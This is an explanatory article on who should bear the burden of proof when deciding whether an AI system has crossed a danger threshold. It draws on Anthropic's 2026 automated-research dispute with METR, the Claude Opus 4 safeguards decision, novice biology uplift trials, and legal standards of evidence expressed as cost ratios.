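# Burden of proof in deciding whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold

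## What a danger threshold is and what "burden of proof" means

A danger threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer should stop work on a system or put stronger safeguards around it. Several AI developers have named such thresholds, and some governments now expect them to. It is often hard to tell whether a system has reached one, because the tests are imprecise and competent people disagree about what the results mean. The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. Depending on the rule, work either continues until somebody shows that the system is dangerous or stops until somebody shows that it is safe.

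### A disputed result at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, two teams disagreed over whether Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had reached a threshold it had set for itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. One way to reach it is for the company's AI progress to double in pace, with automated research as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

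METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, saw the unredacted report and was less sure. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's researchers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

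More data did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its best estimate was that capabilities were now improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version of the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not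 seen the redacted material.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

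### Danger thresholds and the tests behind them

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Governments have begun to build on the practice. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to defining at least one tier of risk that their model has not yet reached.

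The thresholds most often concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The Emirati company G42 watches for the point at which a model's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". That wording, read literally, includes much ordinary coding help, so outsiders have to guess where G42 would draw the line.

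Anthropic's threshold for automated research is much more exact. The company would reach it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also reach it if it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest pace it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research, and twice the pace it would have expected without AI's help. Automation would have to be a plausible source of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend would have to look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

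"Double" here has a technical meaning: as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the old pace. Since progress multiplies, the numbers grow quickly. In Anthropic's example, a company triples its computing power and its algorithmic efficiency every year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate the gain would be 81-fold. On the same arithmetic a factor of 1.97 gives about 76-fold, while METR's range of 1.3 to 3 runs from about 17-fold to more than 700-fold. (METR measured progress on an index of capabilities, so the conversion only gives a sense of scale.)

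The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. At OpenAI's "High" level, a model needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. At its "Critical" level, a model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. So a halt can mean stopping training, use inside the company, or release, and people who agree on one may well disagree on another.

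Developers and outside testers judge where a system stands relative to a threshold by running capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when people try hard to bring out its abilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology tasks. These tests are all proxies, since nobody asks novices to build a weapon. People therefore have to infer from the results whether the model has reached the threshold, and careful people can reach different conclusions.

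Better models have made it harder to rule out a capability, that is, to show to a stated standard that a system is below the threshold. A low score on a hard test is fairly good evidence that it is below, but a test is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates a model just short of the threshold from one well past it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's report of February 2026, notes that models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. By August, models had also saturated the best of its task-based tests, according to a commentary on the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

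### Five questions inside one phrase

In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor call the legal concept of burden of proof "notoriously complex and ambiguous", and legal systems treat it in different ways. The distinction between the burden of persuasion and the burden of production carries over to AI particularly well. A legal reference text, *Section 6 Persuasion and Production*, defines the burden of persuasion as a party's duty to convince the fact-finder (the judge or jury) to see the facts in that party's favour. The burden of production is the duty to introduce enough evidence on an issue for the fact-finder to decide it. A party that fails to meet the burden of production can lose before anyone weighs the evidence.

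The same side often carries both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor must both produce evidence on every element of the crime and persuade, according to the textbook section *§ 4.04 Burden of Production*. But the two burdens can also fall on different sides. Both parties to a lawsuit usually have burdens of production at some stage, according to FindLaw's *Burden Of Production*, and in some proceedings one side's evidence shifts that burden to the other.

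In arguments about AI systems, "burden of proof" usually means the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of production is the duty to run tests and hand over the results. A policy also needs a standard of evidence, an interim default (what happens to the system while the question is open) and someone to make the decision. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, as it stood in the summer and autumn of 2026, specifies each of these.

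| Question | Term | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive? | Burden of proof | Those who think the models have crossed: the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is |
| Who must supply evidence? | Burden of production | Anthropic, in a risk report every three to six months |
| How strong must the evidence be? | Standard of evidence | Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling; automation need only be a plausible cause |
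| What happens meanwhile? | Interim default | In practice, development continues |
| Who decides? | Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy |

The standard of evidence is mixed, because anyone arguing that the models have crossed the threshold needs a fairly firm case that progress has doubled, or will, but only a plausible case that automation is the reason. Courts use several standards, from "preponderance of the evidence" in civil cases to "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal ones, as EBSCO's *Burden of proof* explains, but a single AI threshold can combine more than one. The interim default can also differ between stages of a system's life, such as development and release. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had no plan to release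 one of its stronger internal models and was not slowing development broadly.

The five answers can vary independently. Suppose a law bars the release of any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Legislators could put the burden of proof on a regulator, so that a model with inconclusive results can be released, and still require the developer to run the tests and hand over all the evidence. They could require the regulator to show that the model is probably over the threshold, or that it almost certainly is. The developer might be allowed to sell the model during the regulator's review, or might have to hold it back, and either a minister or a court could make the final decision. If legislators then moved the burden of proof to the developer and changed nothing else, the developer would run the same tests and the same official would read the results. The only difference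 would be that models with inconclusive results could not be released.

How long a developer waits to release a system depends on both who has the burden of proof and whether release is allowed during the review. A developer that doesn't have to prove anything but can't release until the regulator finishes can wait longer than one that has to prove safety but can sell in the meantime.

### The two rules

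Under an evidence-of-danger rule, development continues unless someone shows that the system has crossed the threshold. The typical error under this rule is a missed danger, where a developer continues with a system that has crossed it. Under an evidence-of-safety rule, development stops unless someone shows that the system has not crossed the threshold or that the risk is contained. The typical error here is a false alarm, where a developer halts work on a system that has not crossed it.

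When METR published its findings on 5 November, an evidence-of-danger rule would have required anyone who wanted Anthropic to halt to show an acceleration of at least 2. METR's best estimate was about 2, but its range extended down to 1.3, and most of the researchers closest to the private figures doubted that the July models had crossed the threshold. Under any standard requiring much more than a 50% probability, the case for a halt would have failed, and Anthropic would have continued training, using and releasing its models.

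Under an evidence-of-safety rule, Anthropic would have had to show that the acceleration was below 2. It could hardly have done so when the range reached 3 and an outside reviewer thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed. It could still have tried to show that the risk was contained. METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low would have helped, but that judgement covered models nearly four months old, and whether "low" is enough depends on the standard. If Anthropic could not show this either, it would have had to stop.

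When neither side can prove its case to the required standard, the burden of proof determines the outcome. Changing who bears that burden can therefore reverse the outcome without a new experiment or a different interpretation of the 1.97 figure.

After Anthropic's determination of 10 November, the dispute shifted from whether it had crossed the threshold to what should follow. The policy allows for a doubling that the company only expects, so forecasts could count as evidence, and once Anthropic had accepted them it could no longer argue that it was below the threshold. An evidence-of-danger rule would now require the halt or the stronger safeguards attached to the threshold, while an evidence-of-safety rule would let Anthropic continue only if it showed that the risk was contained. Anthropic's actual policy lists plans for this point, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical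 AI development activity and risk reports with outside review, but no automatic halt. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

### How the argument entered AI policy

The dispute over who must prove what dates from 2023, when tests for dangerous capabilities were becoming one of the most discussed ideas in AI governance. Some people in the field held that a company should be free to deploy a model as long as ARC Evals (later METR) could find nothing wrong with it. Critics objected that this left evaluators to prove a model dangerous and required no evidence from developers, so a model passed as safe whenever the evaluators found nothing. They wanted developers to provide evidence of safety and a government or government-approved body to review it.

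Others replied that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so the demand amounted to a ban. Some who sympathised with the critics preferred the term "burden of evidence", because the most a developer could realistically offer was a record of how hard it had looked for problems. They were in effect proposing a burden of production instead of the burden of proof the critics had asked for.

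Anthropic's own policy has since moved toward requiring evidence of safety, then partly away from it. In October 2024 it adopted a version under which, as a commenter read it in the forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, executives would approve or reject an affirmative case that a new model did not cross a threshold. That is close to an evidence-of-safety rule, with the developer as judge. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, arguing that a developer which paused alone might let rivals with weaker protections set the pace. Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but says it cannot commit to doing so unilaterally. It binds itself only if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would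 then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed to get that argument, for as long as it believed its lead was significant.

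## When neither danger nor safety can be shown

The burden of proof mattered so much in Anthropic's dispute of autumn 2026 because the evidence was too weak for either side to prove its case. The grey zone is the range of cases like this, in which nobody can show danger or safety to the required standard. Its width depends on how much certainty each rule demands.

### The two cut-offs

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that a system has crossed a danger threshold. Under an evidence-of-danger rule, the developer must halt only if p is above some high value h. Under an evidence-of-safety rule, the developer may continue only if p is below some low value c.

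| Probability that the system has crossed | Evidence-of-danger rule | Evidence-of-safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below c | Continue | Continue |
| Between c and h | Continue | Halt |
| Above h | Halt | Halt |

The two rules give opposite orders only when p lies between c and h. Suppose that c is 5% and h is 95%. At a p of 2% the developer continues under both rules, and at 98% it stops under both, so it makes no difference who has the burden of proof. At 40% it makes all the difference. The further apart c and h are, the more cases end up like this. If they were equal, the grey zone would disappear. (The right values depend on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a false alarm.)

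Reviewers who disagree about p can still agree that a case is in the grey zone. If one puts the probability at 20% and another at 70%, both should accept that neither danger nor safety has been shown under these cut-offs.

A reviewer needs strong evidence to leave the range where neither danger nor safety can be shown. A reviewer who starts with a 50% probability that the system has crossed the threshold reaches 95% only after seeing evidence that is 19 times as likely if the system has crossed it as if it hasn't. Reaching 5% takes evidence that is 19 times as likely if the system hasn't crossed it. Several weaker results can together be as strong, provided they are independent of one another.

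Showing that the risk is contained, the other way to satisfy an evidence-of-safety rule, leaves p where it is.

### Why Anthropic expects the gap to last

The term "grey zone" comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's (2026) personal account of the Anthropic policy rewrite he led that February. A developer is in this zone when it can no longer argue convincingly that risks are low but does not yet have a "broadly compelling case" that they are high. Karnofsky thinks the zone could be vast and expects Anthropic to be in it for a long time.

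Karnofsky helped METR develop the first policies of this kind in 2023. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross before they imposed serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Capability evaluations were less informative than he had expected, and policymakers were less willing to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe.

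Karnofsky's upper limit is demanding because a "broadly compelling" case has to persuade governments, many of which have economic reasons to resist. A company's own officers might be convinced much sooner. His grey zone is therefore wider than the one a company would face if it compared its own estimate with h, partly for political reasons.

Anthropic (2026) gave a more technical explanation when it announced the new policy. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Quick, easy tests can therefore raise p above c fairly early, while only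 slow, expensive experiments have much chance of raising it above h.

Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, a developer's own estimate of p is least reliable near the cut-off, where small differences matter most.

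Both accounts come from people at a company that had just loosened its commitments, so the writers had a motive to stress how hard it is to prove danger or safety. Still, the published evidence on biological weapons mostly supports what they wrote.

### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it publicly acknowledged that it could not show whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. This was the lower threshold, for significant help to people with basic technical training, which then covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological and chemical ones.

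Under the policy of the time, a model that had reached this threshold needed a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic explained when it announced the decision that any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold needed them too. This was an evidence-of-safety rule, but a developer that failed to prove its case had to add safeguards rather than stop.

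Anthropic judged that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, met the test because it was sufficiently far below the threshold, though it had improved on some proxy tasks for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 was clearly better on some of these tasks, and some of the outside experts who tested it said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

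The evidence also included a small trial, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. A trial like this could hardly have proved that Opus 4 was dangerous, because a couple of unusually able participants could change the result in groups this small, and a good written plan does not show that its author could carry it out.

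After the whole set of tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had the capability. That was enough for Anthropic to apply the safeguards as a precaution, though it said it had not determined whether the model needed them. It did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, did not approach the threshold.

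In the notation above, Anthropic had concluded that p was no longer below c but did not claim that p was above h. Given the same test results, an evidence-of-danger rule would have let Anthropic release Opus 4 with the old safeguards.

The new safeguards included language models that screened users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of material related to biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy it. One control limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Anthropic expected the screening to need a moderate amount of extra computing and to block some legitimate questions by mistake. These drawbacks were small enough for the company to release the model with safeguards that might prove unnecessary. If a rule had required Anthropic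 to withhold Opus 4, acting on the same uncertainty would have been a much greater burden.

The decision was provisional, and Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if it found that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also warned that this takes longer to determine as models get closer to a threshold. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort and a well-funded randomised trial. It couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low either, so it kept the safeguards on.

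### The Active Site trial

The best public evidence on the question comes from a laboratory experiment by Active Site, a research nonprofit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use large language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

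The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included Claude Opus 4, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous material. Participants received goals but no instructions, and staff gave them no technical help. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed their samples did not know which group each person was in.

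The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA), and producing a relatively harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

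Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the language-model group would have raised the ratio to about 1.18.

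Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial, including a pipetting exercise and measuring RNA. They estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio was above 1. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The group with language models also did better at 21 of the 22 monitored steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

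Someone who had to prove danger could not do it with these numbers. The main result leans slightly against the models helping, and the pooled interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The 85.5% probability is that the models help at least a little, which is a much weaker claim than that they help enough to cross the threshold.

Someone who had to prove safety would fail too. The trial found no significant difference, but it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the tasks turned out to be far harder.

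A rough calculation shows how much the main result should change a reviewer's estimate that the threshold has been crossed. Suppose that crossing it means doubling the share of novices who complete the core tasks, and that the only alternative is no effect. The observed counts are about 2.6 times as likely if the models had no effect as if they doubled that share (taking the baseline success rate that best fits each hypothesis). A reviewer who started with an estimate of 50% would come down to about 28%. If crossing meant tripling the success rate, the same reviewer would come down to about 12%. Both figures are within a grey zone from 5% to 95%.

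The results are evidence against a very large effect, since both intervals have an upper limit of 2.62. But Anthropic's threshold does not specify how much help is "significant". A developer could use this trial to make a decent case for safety if it took "significant" to mean a fivefold increase in success, but not if it took it to mean a twofold increase. A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not settle which reading is right.

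It is also unclear how well the laboratory matched the real world. The participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and some of the tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. A determined group could use the models better. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

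The result surprised most experts but changed their view of the overall danger only slightly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. Respondents also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their answer.

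The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the experiment in which 25% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would then have been 0.7%. Even a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only have about doubled their estimate of the risk. Outbreak risk differs from the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, but a government deciding whether to order a halt would care about both.

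The trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of a team of four for more than a year, according to Luca Righetti of METR, one of its senior authors. By his count, four new frontier models launched while it was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4, so even a clear result would have come late for a dispute about that model.

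Righetti thinks the money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study. He proposes holding trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each new model. This would work only where a developer can still strengthen its safeguards after release, so it would be little use for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Knowledge on a screen and work at the bench

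A computer-based study of models from the same period found much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without language models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked either only with models or only without them.

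Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four test collections that had expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

The bottom of this interval is just above the top of Active Site's, but the two studies measured different abilities, so both results could be right. Scale AI, which ran the computer-based study with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, notes that participants would still have had to turn any knowledge into real-world action. The multiplier also started from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts accuracy at about 5% without language models and 17% with them.

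Findings from the UK's AI Security Institute fall somewhere between showing danger and showing safety. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that language models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. The institute tested this in a real laboratory. It also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. That is more worrying than a high score on a quiz, but the statement doesn't specify how often novices succeed, or how much less often they would without the model.

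How much to worry depends largely on what stops a novice from making a virus. If the obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained by doing laboratory work, then a model that answers questions very well may help a novice little, and the Active Site result is the one to trust. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that this obstacle is a poor safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

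In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of Active Site's records. It looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a list. The original paper had counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 went on to make the correct plasmids, so most seemed to have failed during the lab work.

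But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, with the right ones among them. The participants' notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong fragments in their last attempt (including four whom the original paper had already counted as wrong), and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The transcripts showed that the models had often given bad advice on what was purely a computing problem. According to the analysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

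The 41% may well be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose the right fragments could also have been better at laboratory work. SecureBio was also involved in the computer-based study and published the argument against relying on tacit knowledge, so the three sources are not independent. Still, if bad advice from the models caused part of the failure in 2025, the trial is weak evidence that newer models are safe. The new analysis doesn't prove that they are dangerous, since it didn't test novices using them in a laboratory.

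Trials with more experienced people have tested a higher threshold, for help with novel weapons. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, includes one trial on virology protocols and another on planning a biological catastrophe. According to *CB Threat Models*, part of an online summary of the card, the participants were PhD-level biologists with no weapons expertise.

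*Section 2* of the same summary reports that virology trial participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the planning trial, the expert graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and could credibly be carried out. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

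The drop in errors suggests that the models are getting closer to the threshold, although the measure looks noisy because participants with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those with Opus 4.6. A reviewer who had to prove danger could not yet point to a single complete protocol, while one who had to prove safety would need to explain why a model that leaves a biologist with about four critical errors is far enough from one that leaves none.

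## How strong the evidence must be

A cut-off of 5% or 95% is arbitrary unless something justifies it, and the natural justification is the cost of being wrong. Let L be the cost of a missed danger and D the cost of a false alarm. If a developer continues with a system that has a probability p of having crossed the threshold, the expected cost of error is p × L. If it halts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × D, since the halt is a mistake only if the system had not crossed. Halting is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

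p > D / (D + L)

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should halt whenever the probability of danger is above 50%. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off drops to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The cut-off depends only on this ratio, so knowing that the stakes are high is not enough to set it. If both errors became ten times as bad, the cut-off would not change.

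Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, derives the same rule in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013) for any authority that must permit or prohibit an activity. He points out that even a small probability of disaster may justify refusing a licence for a nuclear power plant.

L and D are losses to everyone affected. A company that counted only its own losses would leave out most of the harm from a pandemic and much of the benefit that other people would get from its model.

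L is easy to overstate because crossing a threshold makes a catastrophe more likely but not certain. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and continuing with a system that had crossed would raise the probability of a catastrophe by two percentage points, L is 20 times D and the cut-off is about 5%. L also includes only the harm that a halt would prevent. If rivals were about to release similar systems and a halt would prevent only a tenth of that harm, L would fall to twice D and the cut-off would rise to 33%.

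D depends on which precaution the developer has to take. Suppose that extra safeguards and a delayed release would each prevent 100 units of harm if the system had crossed the threshold. If it had not, the safeguards would cause a loss of 1 unit and the delay a loss of 25. The safeguards are then worth adding once p is above about 1%, but the delay is worthwhile only when p is above 20%. If p is 10%, the developer should add the safeguards and release the model without delay. Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Opus 4, although it published no such calculation.

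Anyone who has settled how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed danger has a single cut-off and therefore no grey zone. Requiring 95% certainty of danger before a halt treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Requiring the probability of danger to be below 5% before work continues reverses that ratio. People who argue about the burden of proof are often arguing about this ratio.

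### The legal standards as cost ratios

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished three standards of evidence by who should bear the risk of error. Under a preponderance of the evidence (or balance of probabilities), the two sides of a civil case share the risk roughly equally. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt puts almost the whole risk on society. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, in cases such as fraud and deportation.

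The law states these standards in words, but *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey that asked 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to put numbers on them. The table gives their average answers, the resulting cut-offs for p, and the cost ratio at which each standard would be right.

| Standard | Judges' average | Halt if danger must be proved | Halt if safety must be proved | Cost ratio |
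|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | p above 54.4% | p above 45.6% | 1.2 to 1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | p above 73.4% | p above 26.6% | 2.8 to 1 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1% | p above 90.1% | p above 9.9% | 9.1 to 1 |

The ratio is how much worse a false alarm must be than a missed danger to justify the standard when someone has to prove danger. When someone has to prove safety, it is the reverse. Requiring proof of danger beyond a reasonable doubt makes sense only if halting a harmless system is about nine times as bad as continuing with a dangerous one. That is hard to defend for a biological weapons threshold, at least when halting means a delay of a few months. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer has to be 99% sure that the system is below the threshold, which is more than these judges would require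 to convict someone of a crime.

Shifting the burden of proof matters much less under a weak standard than under a strong one. The grey zone runs from 45.6% to 54.4% under a preponderance of the evidence, compared with 9.9% to 90.1% under proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

Kaplow objects to using a preponderance standard for such decisions because it leaves out the consequences. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), he compares an ordinary driving test with one for vehicles that carry hazardous materials. An examiner should be much surer that the driver carrying hazardous materials is safe. Drug regulators also don't decide solely on whether a medicine is more than 50% likely to do good, because a large benefit to a minority of patients can outweigh mild side effects in everyone else.

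In *Addington*, the Court also considered whether anyone could meet the standard. Texas wanted to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely, and he denied that he was probably dangerous. The Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was too weak a standard because a person who is wrongly confined loses more than the state does. But it rejected proof beyond a reasonable doubt because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove that someone is likely to be dangerous. It settled on clear and convincing evidence.

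Judging whether a model would help a novice make a weapon is also partly a matter of prediction. A policy that requires proof of danger beyond a reasonable doubt may never halt a model, and one that requires equally strong proof of safety may never approve one. The Court treated this difficulty as a reason to relax the standard, but the cost formula does not adjust for it. If the cut-off is 1% and the best available tests cannot bring p below 10%, the model must still be halted under the formula.

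AI companies also state their standards in words, such as Anthropic's "strong argument", and readers may interpret the same words quite differently. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes an experiment with the vocabulary of the UN's climate panel, which reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Members of the public who read the phrase took it to mean between 65% and 75%. A 90% standard for proving danger implies that a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed danger, while a 65% standard implies that it is less than twice as bad.

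### Whether anyone needs a burden of proof

A person who decides alone can do without a burden of proof. What she needs is her probability before the new evidence (the prior), the strength of that evidence, and the two costs. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system has crossed the threshold than if it has not. With a prior of q, she should halt when:

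likelihood ratio > ((1 − q) / q) × (D / L)

Suppose a decision-maker thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. For a powerful new model, her prior probability of danger is 20%, so she halts if the likelihood ratio in favour of danger exceeds 4 × 1/9, or about 0.44. This means she halts unless the tests favour safety by at least 2.25 to 1, so she appears to follow an evidence-of-safety rule. For a small model with a prior of 2%, the threshold is 49 × 1/9, or about 5.4. She continues unless the tests favour danger by more than 5.4 to 1, which looks like an evidence-of-danger rule. The apparent burden of proof in each case follows from her prior and how bad she considers each error, and only the prior differs between the two.

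In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow likewise treats the default as immaterial when an authority is deciding whether to allow a future activity, because it matters only in an exact tie. He compares the authority to a doctor choosing a treatment. The doctor considers how likely the patient is to be ill and the benefits and side effects of treatment, and doesn't need a rule about which side must prove its case.

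The usual reply is that institutions have many members, who disagree about both the prior and the costs. Suppose two members of a review board have read the same test results. One thinks there is a 20% chance that the system has crossed the threshold and considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm, so her cut-off is 10% and she votes to halt. The other puts the chance at 70% but considers a false alarm four times as bad as a missed danger, so his cut-off is 80% and he votes to continue. The member who is less convinced that the system has crossed the threshold therefore wants to stop it. More testing would lead them to vote the same way only if her estimate fell below 10% or his rose above 80%.

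The board still has to act on Monday. *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion* makes a similar point about civil courts, which exist partly to settle disputes and so must decide reasonably quickly as well as correctly. A burden of proof determines what a divided board should do, and the members can agree on it before they know which model they will be judging or whose it is.

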